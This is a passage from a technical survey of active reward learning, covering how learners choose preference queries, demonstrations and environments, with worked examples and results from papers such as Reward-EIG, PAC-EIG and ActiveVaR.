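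Sadigh and colleagues scored queries by volume removal. Later work largely replaced this with information gain, because identical options maximise volume removal. To find a query, they optimised the robot's controls directly, so a question could contain any behaviour the robot could produce. This made the search slow, and the person had to wait for it after every answer. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports timings for this kind of search on simulated tasks. It took between 36 and 146 seconds per query on four of them, and could not produce queries in a reasonable time on a fifth, which involved a Fetch robot's arm.

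### Asking in batches

The batch alternative chooses ten queries at once from a pool of 500,000 random pairs of trajectories, which takes about 3 seconds per query. Some of the speed-up comes from the ready-made pool rather than from batching, since the slower method searched all possible controls. That search also failed to find good queries on two of the tasks, where the batch method learned more from the same number of answers. Several people with similar preferences can also answer a batch in parallel.

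The drawback of a batch is that the learner has to choose all ten queries before seeing any answers. If it takes the ten highest-scoring queries, many will be near-copies of one another. Finding the best combination of ten from a shortlist of 200 would mean checking about $2 \times 10^{16}$ combinations.

Biyik and colleagues tried several shortcuts, of which the most successful uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. In its simplest form, it gives two queries with scores $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $s$ a joint value of

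$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1 - s^2)$$

Two queries that each score 1 but have a similarity of 0.9 to each other have a combined value of 0.19. Replacing one of them with a query that scores 0.7 but has a similarity of 0.1 to the other raises the value to 0.49. The learner builds its batch by repeatedly adding whichever query gives the set the highest value. A shortcut called successive elimination finds the two most similar queries on the shortlist, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten are left.

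In tests with simulated users who never made mistakes and 100 random reward functions per task, the first method learned fastest on four of the five tasks and successive elimination was fastest on the fifth. Ten people then answered 150 questions each about driving and another 150 about tossing an object into a basket, with successive elimination choosing the batches. The learned driving looked safe and sensible after about 70 answers, and the tossing looked reasonable after about 100. One participant preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the learner's estimate for that person differed accordingly. The study with people had no comparison group, so it shows that the loop works with human answers but not how many questions it saves.

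### Getting more from each answer

A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, and less if the person finds it hard to decide. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, let people answer "About Equal". They add a parameter $\delta$ for the smallest difference a person can perceive. If $\Delta$ is the reward of A minus the reward of B, then

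$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta - \Delta}}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + \Delta}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

With $\delta = 1$, a person who values the options equally answers "About Equal" 46 per cent of the time. If A is 2 units better, that falls to 22 per cent. The person then wrongly picks B 5 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent if they have to choose A or B. In simulations, the extra option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. The learner can also estimate $\delta$ for each person along with the weights.

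Another way to get more information is to ask for the reason behind a choice. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) follow each comparison with a question about which feature was most responsible for the choice. They assume that people tend to name the feature whose weight, multiplied by its difference between the two trajectories, is largest. In a driving simulation with seven features, the two-part questions led to lower regret than the same number of comparisons alone. They still helped when the simulated users made mistakes.

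A small pilot study with real users suggested that adding a feature question also improved answers to the comparison itself. Basu and colleagues estimated a reliability $\beta$ of 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 for comparisons with a feature question. For options half a unit of reward apart, these values correspond to choosing correctly 69 per cent and 94 per cent of the time. The feature question may not explain the whole improvement, because the learner also chose different pairs, which differed on only a few features and were probably easier to judge. In a later lab study, participants preferred the driving that the car had learned from the two-part questions.

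### Starting from demonstrations

A learner with no information about the weights must use its first questions to learn basic things, such as whether the robot should approach the goal. One demonstration can settle many of these at once. In the method that Bıyık and colleagues call DemPref, the person first demonstrates the task, and the posterior from that demonstration becomes the prior for the comparisons.

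Experiments on three simulated tasks measured how closely the learned weights pointed in the same direction as the true ones. With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, the learner did as well as it did without a demonstration after 30 comparisons in driving, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with a robot arm. On the arm task, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, the learner improved more slowly when it started with three demonstrations than with one, because the three made it more confident in the wrong weights.

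The order of demonstrations and questions also matters in theory. A demonstration the learner doesn't control provides the same information whenever it arrives, but the learner can target a question better after seeing the demonstration. Bıyık and colleagues use this argument to prove that demonstrations should come first. The argument is sound for a single question, but for a series it also requires the greedily chosen questions to be at least as informative in total as any others, which greedy selection does not guarantee. In their simulations with one demonstration and 15 questions, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better.

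Fifteen people then trained a physical Fetch robot to reach a goal while keeping its arm low and avoiding an obstacle. Each used two systems. One learned from five demonstrations, which participants gave by steering the arm with a keyboard, and the other from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts so that both systems would learn about equally well from a simulated user. When the robot performed the task in a new layout, participants judged that the second system did it better, and they preferred to use it in future.

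Many participants had struggled with the keyboard, and the system that relied on demonstrations alone often put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. In one test layout the obstacle was closer than it had been in training, and the robot sometimes did not try to reach the goal. But participants did not find the combined system significantly easier to use, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question. The study is good evidence for adding comparisons to demonstrations, but because it had no condition with randomly chosen comparisons, it does not show how much the active choice of comparisons contributed.

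### Aiming questions at what the demonstrations missed

A person demonstrating a task to a robot may concentrate on keeping a coffee cup upright and give little thought to how close the robot's arm comes to someone nearby. A learner that assumes the demonstration reflects all of the person's preferences may conclude that this distance does not matter, or even that being close is good. It then has to use its first questions to correct the mistake.

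Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, try to prevent this by adjusting the prior before the first comparison. They begin with a diagnosis of the demonstrations, which divides the features into three groups:

- For features that the person controlled well, the learner keeps what it inferred from the demonstrations.
- For relevant features that the person neglected, it discards the inference and treats all weights as equally plausible.
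- For features that a language model judges irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple on the table, it assumes that the weight is close to zero.

Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so a learner that maximises information gain will ask about them without a special score. The learner can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

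In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, the adjusted prior improved the reward of the learned behaviour by 13 per cent on average after five questions and by 11 per cent after ten, compared with the usual method of starting from demonstrations. The largest improvement was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in a case where the demonstrations had neglected two features. Telling simulated users what to focus on helped at first, but performance later declined when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature. By then the learner had estimated that feature's weight fairly well, and the answers gave no information about how to balance it against the others.

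Twelve people answered ten comparisons per task in the coffee scene. The adjusted prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. However, the demonstrations were simulated, the learner was given the correct diagnosis, and participants received a list of the objectives. Merker and colleagues also scored the result against a fixed reward function, not the participants' own preferences. The study therefore shows that people can answer targeted questions well, but it does not test whether the whole method works when it starts from a real person's demonstrations and the diagnosis may be wrong.

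### Choosing among reward functions

Demonstrations give little information about how a person ranks the worse options, so they are a poor guide when the best option is unavailable. Active inverse reward design, the method illustrated earlier by Alice's flight-booking assistant, obtains this ranking by controlling which reward functions the designer can choose from.

If Alice can choose any of 100 reward functions, she will pick one that books the best flight, and asking her again will give the same result. There are only 100 possible answers, so the learner gains at most 6.6 bits. If the learner offers her two at a time, it can leave out the best one and find out how she ranks the others. With enough pairs it could learn her full ranking, which is one of $100!$ possible orders, so the maximum rises to about 525 bits.

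The learner assumes that the designer judges each reward function by the behaviour it produces in the training environment. If $S$ is the set on offer, the probability of choosing $\tilde r$ is

$$P(\tilde r \mid r, S) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r(\xi) \mid \tilde r]\big)}{\sum_{r' \in S} \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r(\xi) \mid r']\big)}$$

where $r$ is the true reward and the expectation is over the trajectories that an agent optimising the chosen reward function would follow. A small set also makes this probability cheaper to compute, because the learner needs a plan only for the options in the set. To build a set, Mindermann and colleagues start with one random reward function and keep adding the one that most increases the information gain. This worked as well as searching 10,000 random sets.

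They tested the method on flight shopping, with 100 flights and 20 features, and on navigation in a 10-by-10 grid. They measured regret in new environments after up to 20 questions. Offering the full set of reward functions worked best for the first question, but even randomly chosen small sets led to lower regret after as few as five questions. Actively chosen sets did better still, and their advantage grew as random sets became less likely to address the remaining uncertainty.

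All of these answers came from simulated designers whose reliability the learner knew. The simulations also assumed that people answer just as accurately when the set is large. In practice, two reward functions with many different weights may be hard to compare, so the paper proposes another type of question, in which the designer adjusts one or a few weights while the rest stay fixed. Neither type of question can show how much the designer cares about a feature that is absent from the training environment.

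In another experiment, the true reward depended on interactions between features, although the learner still asked only about weighted sums of features. It could infer the more complex reward because it learned from the behaviour each option produced. But when the learner wrongly assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum, it became nearly certain of its answer and still had high regret in new environments. Low entropy is therefore a poor sign of success if the true reward function is not among the candidates.

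### When the reward model is a neural network

A neural network can learn a reward without a list of features from an engineer, but the posterior over its parameters is much harder to compute. A small network that takes in 17 numbers about the state and has two layers of 64 units contains 5,377 parameters. Even a Gaussian approximation to the posterior needs a covariance matrix with about 29 million entries to describe how the uncertainties in these parameters are related. The true posterior may also have many separate peaks, which a single Gaussian cannot represent.

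The common workaround is to train an ensemble of networks, often five, from different random starting points and treat them as if they were samples from the posterior. The learner then asks about the pairs on which the networks disagree most, or uses the networks to estimate information gain. It must retrain every network as answers come in, and five networks are a small sample of the reward functions that are still possible.

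Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a posterior over only 200 directions in which the network's parameters can vary. They first train the network on eight labelled comparisons and save its parameters repeatedly during training. From these snapshots they compute the main directions of change, which form the columns of a matrix $A$. Every network they consider then has parameters

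$$\theta = A z + \theta_*$$

where $\theta_*$ is the result of the initial training and $z$ is a list of 200 numbers. A Gaussian over $z$ needs a covariance matrix with just 40,000 entries. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates this Gaussian. The filter approximates the effect of small parameter changes on the predicted answer by a straight line, and it needs only the latest answer, so the learner does not have to retrain on old ones. To score the next question, the learner draws 100 values of $z$, converts each one into a full network and estimates information gain from their predictions.

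On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, the method predicted held-out preferences as well as or better than four alternatives. It took about 12 minutes, roughly a fifth of the time an ensemble needed, while the slowest alternative took 13 hours. The alternatives were slow partly because they retrained on all earlier answers. When Zhou and Biyik gave every method a similar amount of computation, those that relied on repeated gradient training failed to learn the preferences.

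Computing time was reduced more than the number of questions. Active selection clearly improved the ensemble's learning, but with the subspace method its advantage over random questions was small and not statistically significant. The subspace method's lead over the ensemble therefore comes more from how it learns from each answer than from which questions it asks. Policies trained on the different methods' reward models performed about equally well, so predicting preferences better did not lead to better behaviour.

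Those answers came from simulated annotators who made mistakes on roughly 5 to 15 per cent of questions. With labels crowd-sourced from real people, none of the five methods predicted preferences well, and active selection did not beat random questions for any of them. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators differed from one another in their preferences, which a model of a single person's reward cannot capture.

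## Choosing where to ask for a demonstration

A learner that asks for demonstrations must choose the states from which the expert acts, for one step or for a whole trajectory. In this section, the learner knows the environment's dynamics and cannot change them, so it only decides where the expert starts. It would learn nothing useful from many states, because the expert's action there is already predictable or doesn't affect anything the person cares about.

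### Uncertainty about the expert's action

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced active IRL with a score now known as policy entropy. They did not score a state by how uncertain the reward is, since a state with only one available action reveals nothing however uncertain the reward may be. They looked at the expert's policy instead. Each candidate reward implies some probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$. The learner divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and finds $\mu_{sa}(k)$, the share of the posterior that puts this probability in bin $k$. The score is the entropy of these shares, averaged over the actions $A$:

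$$\bar H(s) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\sum_k \mu_{sa}(k)\,\log \mu_{sa}(k)$$

Suppose there are two actions, left and right. If the expert goes left 95 per cent of the time under half of the posterior and 5 per cent of the time under the other half, the score with ten bins is 1 bit. If the expert goes left 50 per cent of the time under every candidate reward, the score is zero, because all the candidates predict that the expert will choose at random.

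Policy entropy can mislead the learner because candidates can differ on how often the expert takes an action while agreeing that it is the best one. Bajgar and colleagues show this with a version of the earlier two-state example. In the first state, one action is worth 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1. In the second state, each action is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise, so the learner does not know which is better. With $\beta = 2$, the expert in the first state takes the better action with a probability of 0.9997 or 0.999994. If the learner counts these as two different values, the policy entropy is 1 bit in the first state and 0.86 bits in the second, so the learner asks about the first state, where it already knows which action is better.

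This example works only if the learner treats two nearly equal probabilities as different. With ten bins, the number Bajgar and colleagues use in their experiments, both probabilities fall into the top bin, so the learner correctly picks the second state. But the learner fails again when the differences in value are smaller. If the first action is ahead by either 0.5 or 1.5 points, the expert takes it 73 or 95 per cent of the time, respectively. Those probabilities fall into different bins, so the first state scores 1 bit again.

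Policy entropy also doesn't account for how soon the agent will reach a state or how bad a mistake there would be. Cohn and colleagues tested it on their 21-by-21 board with a discount factor of 0.2, so rewards beyond the first few moves counted for almost nothing. Choosing states by policy entropy did about as well as choosing them at random.

### The jail that stops all learning

Sehee Kweon, Himchan Hwang and Frank Park proposed a score for whole trajectories in 2023. As Bajgar and colleagues describe it, the learner first averages the candidate rewards' predictions into a single forecast $\hat\pi(a \mid s)$ of the expert's action. It then adds up the entropy of this forecast along the trajectories it expects from a starting state $s_0$:

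$$\alpha(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{s_t \in \tau} H\big(\hat\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Like volume removal, this score does not distinguish between disagreement among the candidates and randomness in the expert's own choices.

In the gridworld with mud, water and lava, this flaw causes a complete failure. The bottom left cell is a jail, which an agent can enter but never leave. The agent can stay where it is or try to move in one of four directions. In the jail, all five actions have the same result, so they are equally good under every possible reward, and a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses among them uniformly at random. The entropy of the forecast is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, the maximum for five actions. A demonstration that starts in the jail stays there, so every step adds another 2.32 bits. The jail therefore gets the highest score of any cell, and the learner asks the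 expert to start there.

The expert's answer is a string of random actions. A ten-step answer has probability $(1/5)^{10}$ under every candidate reward, so Bayes' rule leaves the posterior unchanged. The scores don't change either, so the learner keeps asking for demonstrations from the jail for as long as the expert answers, and never learns anything about mud, water or lava. Terminal states cause the same problem if the learner is free to query them, because no action has any effect there.

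Information gain avoids this problem because it subtracts the entropy that would remain if the learner knew the reward. In the jail, this remaining entropy is also 2.32 bits, so the information gain is zero. Policy entropy also avoids the problem, because every candidate reward gives each action a probability of exactly 0.2.

Milder forms of the problem can occur without a jail. On 8-by-8 boards with random rewards, the action-entropy learner made little progress after about 50 queries, because it kept returning to cells where several actions were similarly good.

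### What a mistake would cost

Cohn and colleagues choose states by expected gain in value, which does account for how serious mistakes are but requires much more planning. In the driving task, policy entropy found better queries when the learner had only a second or two to choose one, while expected gain in value found better ones once the learner had at least 3 seconds.

Choosing a query is far harder when the answer is a whole demonstration. With five actions available, a single-state query has five possible answers, while a five-step demonstration has 3,125. Bajgar and colleagues needed between 5 seconds and 5 minutes to compute one posterior in their gridworlds. If every hypothetical answer required a new posterior, scoring a single starting cell would take more than four hours, even at 5 seconds each.

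Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid hypothetical answers altogether. Their score, ActiveVaR, borrows value at risk from finance, where it describes a loss that an investor will exceed only with some small probability. The learner computes it as follows:

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior.
2. Find the best policy for the most probable reward function.
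3. For each state and each sampled reward, compute the regret of starting in that state and following that policy.
4. Sort the regrets for each state and take a high percentile, such as the 95th.
5. Ask the expert about the state where this number is highest.

The highest value at risk also provides a stopping rule. If the learner expresses regret as a percentage of the best possible return, it can stop asking for demonstrations when this value falls below, say, 5 per cent.

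In one gridworld, an agent that starts anywhere on the right side has to cross a blue cell. After one question about a state next to a blue cell, a learner that uses the entropy of the expert's actions asks about another such state. ActiveVaR instead asks about a state next to a yellow cell, because the agent has to cross blue anyway and knowing more about the blue cells would not change its route.

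Brown and colleagues also used ActiveVaR to teach a robot where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. The robot generated 50 random arrangements of the other objects and requested a demonstration for the riskiest one. Over 100 simulated trials, this led to smaller placement errors than choosing an arrangement at random, and the 95th percentile was an accurate upper bound on the robot's actual worst error. In a gridworld with barriers, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to make the worst-case regret small.

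ActiveVaR can fail because it attributes regret to the state where the agent starts, even if the mistake that causes it happens later. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with two states in a row. In the first, one action earns 2 points and the other loses 2, and both lead to the second state, where one action earns 10 points, the other loses 10, and the episode ends. The learner knows these amounts but not which action is which, so any policy has a one in four chance of being wrong in both states.

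With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that starts in the first state and chooses wrongly in both states loses $4 + 0.9 \times 20 = 22$ points compared with the best policy. An agent that starts in the second state can lose only 20, so ActiveVaR asks about the first state. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, its expected regret is 10.5 points. A correct answer about the first state reduces this to 9.5, while a correct answer about the second reduces it to 1. This problem arises only when the expert gives a single action, because a full demonstration from the first state would pass through both states and show the right action in each.

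### Critiques instead of demonstrations

People may find it hard to name the best action in one isolated state, and some cannot operate the robot at all. In Cui and Niekum's *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, the robot shows a trajectory, and the person divides it into good and bad segments. Each segment's label applies to every action in it.

To choose a trajectory, the learner first samples reward functions from its posterior and generates candidate trajectories from the best policy for each. This gives every candidate a recognisable purpose. A trajectory assembled one informative action at a time might just move back and forth, which would be hard for a person to judge. For one action, the score is

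$$G = P(\text{good})\,D_{\text{good}} + P(\text{bad})\,D_{\text{bad}}$$

where each $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the posterior after that label and the current one, a measure of how far the label would move the learner's beliefs. This is the information gain of the label. For a whole trajectory, the learner works along the path, assumes that each earlier action has received its expected label, and adds up the scores. It multiplies each step's score by 0.9 once more than the step before, since later scores depend on more assumptions.

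Cui and Niekum tested the method on 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds with 48 features and trajectories of eight steps. A critique took about two dividing marks on average and gave the learner eight labels. A second learner, which used policy entropy, asked for the correct action in eight separate states per round. This learner did better at first, because a correct action is more informative than learning that some action is bad, but the critique learner slowly caught up. If one dividing mark takes as much effort as one demonstrated action, critiques led to lower regret for the same effort. No person was involved, so the study does not test that assumption.

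The label formula has a flaw when several actions are equally good. It sets the chance of a "good" label equal to the chance that a Boltzmann-rational expert would pick the action. With two equally good actions, this chance is at most 50 per cent for each, although a careful person would label both as good. The learner therefore treats a "good" label as evidence that the action is better than all the others.

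The method is also slow. Brown and colleagues measured 866 seconds for one round, compared with 0.01 seconds for a simpler alternative. In the alternative, the robot shows its current policy starting from the state with the highest value at risk. The robot learned less per critique this way, but did better than with random starting states. The advantage over random was small on boards where almost any trajectory was informative, and much larger when only a few starting states were informative.

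### Seeking information about the reward

Reward-EIG applies information gain to whole demonstrations ("EIG" stands for expected information gain). Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate it by simulation:

1. Draw reward functions from the posterior and compute the Boltzmann-rational policy for each.
2. For a candidate starting state, simulate demonstrations from each of these policies.
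3. Compute the probability of each simulated demonstration $\tau$ under the reward that generated it, by multiplying the probabilities of its actions.
4. Compute the average probability of the same demonstration under all the sampled rewards.
5. Take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, and average the results over all the simulations.

In symbols, the score is

$$\alpha(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid r, s_0}\big[\log p(\tau \mid r, s_0) - \log p(\tau \mid s_0)\big]$$

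Suppose two rewards are equally likely and the expert will pass two junctions. At each one, the expert turns left with probability 0.9 under the first reward and 0.1 under the second. Two left turns in a row have a probability of 0.81 under the first reward and 0.01 under the second, for an average of 0.41. If the first reward is the true one, two left turns give $\log_2(0.81/0.41)$, or 0.98 bits, of information about the reward. The average over all possible demonstrations is 0.74 bits, compared with 0.53 bits for a question about one junction. The second junction adds less than the first because both turns give evidence about the same unknown reward.

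More simulations make the estimate more accurate, but some starting states need more than others. Bajgar and colleagues run a few for each state, then add more for the states whose score could still plausibly be the highest. When they spread the simulations evenly instead, they needed about twice as many to reduce uncertainty about the reward by the same amount.

They also compared demonstrations with single actions. For the same number of queries, whole demonstrations were more informative. But the demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps, and the learner gained more from that many single actions in states it chose than from one demonstration. On the board with the jail, where a few cells held nearly all the information, single actions were almost as informative per query as demonstrations. Which type is better therefore depends on how much more effort a demonstration takes than a single action.

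### Seeking information about the apprentice's mistakes

Reward-EIG may lead a learner to query how bad lava is even when it already has enough information to avoid it. PAC-EIG instead targets a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which here means that its regret is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Bajgar and colleagues show why the obvious target, information about the policy's regret, fails. Suppose a safe action is worth 0 and two risky actions are worth +50 and −100, but the learner does not know which risky action is which. Each has an average value of −25, so the learner takes the safe action. Its regret is then 50, whichever risky action is the good one. Because there is no uncertainty about regret to reduce, the learner would not ask for a demonstration, even though one answer could gain it 50 points.

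PAC-EIG solves this by comparing the apprentice's action $\pi(s)$ with each alternative $a$ separately:

$$R(s,a) = \max\{0,\; Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))\}$$

This is how much better the alternative would be if the agent acted optimally afterwards. In the example, it is either 50 or 0 for each risky action, so the learner can see that there is something to find out. To compute the score, the learner goes through four steps:

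1. It draws samples of $Q^*$ from the posterior. In each state, the apprentice provisionally takes the action that is most likely to be optimal.
2. For each sample, it gives every alternative action one of three labels. The apprentice's choice is "correct" if $R(s,a)$ is zero, "approximately correct" if it is below $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, and "not correct" otherwise.
3. It simulates a demonstration from the candidate starting state under each sample.
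4. It computes how probable each action in the demonstration is on average among the samples with the same labels, and multiplies these probabilities. It then compares the result with the demonstration's probability without knowledge of the labels, using the same logarithm as Reward-EIG.

The second step includes the factor $(1-\gamma)$ because a loss of $x$ at every time step adds up to a total discounted loss of $x/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the apprentice can therefore lose at most 0.01 per time step. Multiplying averages in the fourth step is exact for a single action but only approximate for a longer demonstration, because it ignores that the same reward function explains all the actions.

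The middle label separates "correct" from "not correct" by a fixed margin, so the expert would behave measurably differently in the two cases. Bajgar and colleagues use this to prove a bound on the expected number of queries. Melo and Lopes (2013) had already proved such a bound for another active method in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Plain PAC-EIG treats all states as equally important. The occupancy-weighted version multiplies each $R(s,a)$ by the expected discounted number of visits to the state under the apprentice's policy:

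$$\nu(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t\,P(S_t = s)$$

The thresholds stay the same. If an action loses 0.3 points in a cell with 0.02 expected visits, the weighted loss is 0.006, which is below 0.01, so the action is "approximately correct". In a cell with two expected visits, the weighted loss is 0.6 and the action is "not correct". The learner can then neglect cells that it will hardly ever enter, but its policy may be unreliable if the agent later has to start somewhere else. The unweighted version is better suited to that situation.

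### Results on small boards

Bajgar and colleagues ran each experiment 16 times with different random seeds and used simulated experts whose $\beta$ the learner knew. On the 6-by-6 board with the jail, Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs, while the action-entropy learner never left the jail.

The 10-by-10 boards had a separate random reward for each cell and only two starting cells. Each query was for one action. By about query 50, the occupancy-weighted version of PAC-EIG had reached zero true regret, and its posterior gave at least a 90 per cent chance that regret was no more than 0.1. Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR had higher regret throughout this period. Plain PAC-EIG did about as well as those two, so the improvement came from the weighting.

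On the 8-by-8 boards, where the agent could start in any cell, the new scores did better than policy entropy and action entropy, but ActiveVaR roughly matched them on both regret and uncertainty about the reward. Its tendency to ask too early along a path evidently did little harm. Bajgar and colleagues themselves call ActiveVaR a strong option.

### Moving beyond small boards

Most of these scores require a posterior over $Q^*$ or over the expert's policy, and sampling one by a random walk is too slow in large environments. QVIRL, the 2026 method by Bajgar and colleagues, instead uses a neural network to represent a distribution over $Q^*$. For any state and action, the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of $Q^*$, and a short list of numbers that determines how strongly this value is correlated with others. The correlations are necessary because the values of neighbouring states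 depend on one another.

Active learning also needs accurate uncertainty estimates. On 100 random 8-by-8 boards, QVIRL's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward of a cell 90 per cent of the time. Those of AVRIL, an earlier method designed for larger problems, did so only 52 per cent of the time, so AVRIL was far too confident. When Reward-EIG chose where to request up to 30 five-step demonstrations, QVIRL learned almost as well as a method that samples from the true posterior, whereas AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 demonstrations.

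The larger test was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Eight numbers, including height, speed and tilt, describe the craft's state, and the learner has four actions. QVIRL began with one complete landing by the expert. For each query, it chose one of 100 candidate states, and the expert flew ten steps from there. Over 10 runs, both Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR led to substantially better landings than random queries.

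This shows that active IRL can work in a continuous environment, but the test compared it only with random selection. The expert was a trained program, and the 100 candidate states came from its own flights, so the learner did not have to search for sensible situations to ask about. Bajgar and colleagues also had to modify the simulator so it could start from any chosen state. For the two Atari games, they trained QVIRL on fixed sets of demonstrations, without letting it choose any queries.

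## Choosing the environment in which the expert acts

Some learners can change the environment's dynamics as well as choose where the expert starts, for example by moving the walls of a maze, changing the weight of an object that a robot arm lifts, or icing the road in a driving simulator. Such a learner can find out things about the reward that no number of demonstrations in one environment would show, provided that the expert wants the same things in every environment.

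### Why demonstrations in one environment stop helping

Suppose a hall's left door leads to a library and its right door leads to a kitchen. The learner works out from how often an expert uses each door that going left is 4.5 points better. With a discount factor of 0.9, there are at least two explanations. Going through the left door may itself earn 4.5 points more, or the library may be worth 5 points more than the kitchen, since $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. More demonstrations in the same building will only make the estimate of 4.5 more precise. But if the learner changes the building so that both doors lead to the kitchen, any preference that remains must be for the door itself.

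Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much stays unknown in a single environment. Their expert gets a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, which makes it Boltzmann-rational if $Q^*$ includes the bonus. Let $v(s)$ be the value of state $s$ to this expert. Its choices then satisfy $\log \pi(a \mid s) = \beta\,[Q^*(s,a) - v(s)]$. Replacing $Q^*(s,a)$ with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and solving for the reward, gives

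$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[v(s')\big]$$

With enough demonstrations, the learner knows $\pi$ perfectly but knows nothing about $v$. It can pick any value of $v$ for each state, and the formula will return a reward function that produces exactly the behaviour it observed. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 unknown rewards. The expert's behaviour supplies only 80 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which leaves 20 undetermined.

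Behaviour in another environment gives a similar formula with different state values, and both formulas must return the same reward function. In the example, this makes 100 equations for 40 unknown state values. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test of whether the equations are sufficient. For $n$ states and $k$ actions, two environments determine the reward function up to an added constant if and only if

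$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

where $P^i_a$ contains the next-state probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and $\gamma_i$ is the discount factor there. If the two environments are identical, the left and right halves of the matrix are the same, so the rank is at most $n$ and the test fails. Two environments that differ only slightly may pass it and still be of little use, because small errors in the estimated behaviour then cause large errors in the reward.

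In some settings, no set of environments is enough to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem in which part of the state, such as the weather or a stock price, changes in a way that depends only on its own past. A person may enjoy sunny days, but if nothing they do affects the weather, this preference never influences their choices. Failing to learn the preference therefore does no harm as long as nobody gains control of the weather.

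### Two kinds of ambiguity

In 2016, Amin and Singh introduced the idea of a learner that chooses the environments in which the expert acts. They began by distinguishing two reasons why behaviour may fail to determine a reward function.

Representational unidentifiability arises because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number never changes which policy is best. Neither does adding a constant to every reward, because the agent acts forever and so cannot collect the constant more often by taking longer. Amin and Singh therefore rescale each reward function so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. They prove that two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in all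 environments only if they are identical after rescaling. Potential shaping does not arise, because their rewards depend on the state alone. Even with a free choice of environments, the learner cannot rule out the all-zero reward.

Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any that the learner has tried. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent takes the shortest path through a maze to cell x, and the path passes through cell y. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps y has a smaller reward too. The learner moves the walls, and the agent's new route shows that y is rewarding. In another maze, the agent prefers y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.8, the extra 7 steps to x multiply its reward by $0.8^7$, or 0.21, so y must be worth at least a fifth as much as x.

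### Finding every reward by binary search

A learner that can choose any dynamics can eliminate experimental unidentifiability. Amin and Singh's method first finds the best and worst states, then locates every other state on the scale between them. Suppose states A, B, C and D have unknown rewards of 2, 12, 5 and 8. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, these rewards become 0, 1, 0.3 and 0.6.

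In environment 1, the learner links A with B and C with D. In each state, the expert can stay or move to the linked state. It moves from A to B and from C to D, so the best state must be B or D, and the worst must be A or C. In environment 2, the learner links B with D and A with C. The expert stays in B and moves from A to C, so B is the best state and A is the worst.

The learner then turns A and B into states that the expert can never leave. In C and D, the expert can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads to B with probability $p$ and to A otherwise. The learner infers that the state's rescaled reward is below $p$ if the expert gambles and above $p$ if it stays. The learner sets $p$ separately for each state, always at the midpoint of the range in which that state's rescaled reward could still lie.

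| Environment | $p$ in C | Expert in C | Range for C | $p$ in D | Expert in D | Range for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | gambles | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | stays | 0.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | stays | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 | gambles | 0.5 to 0.75 |
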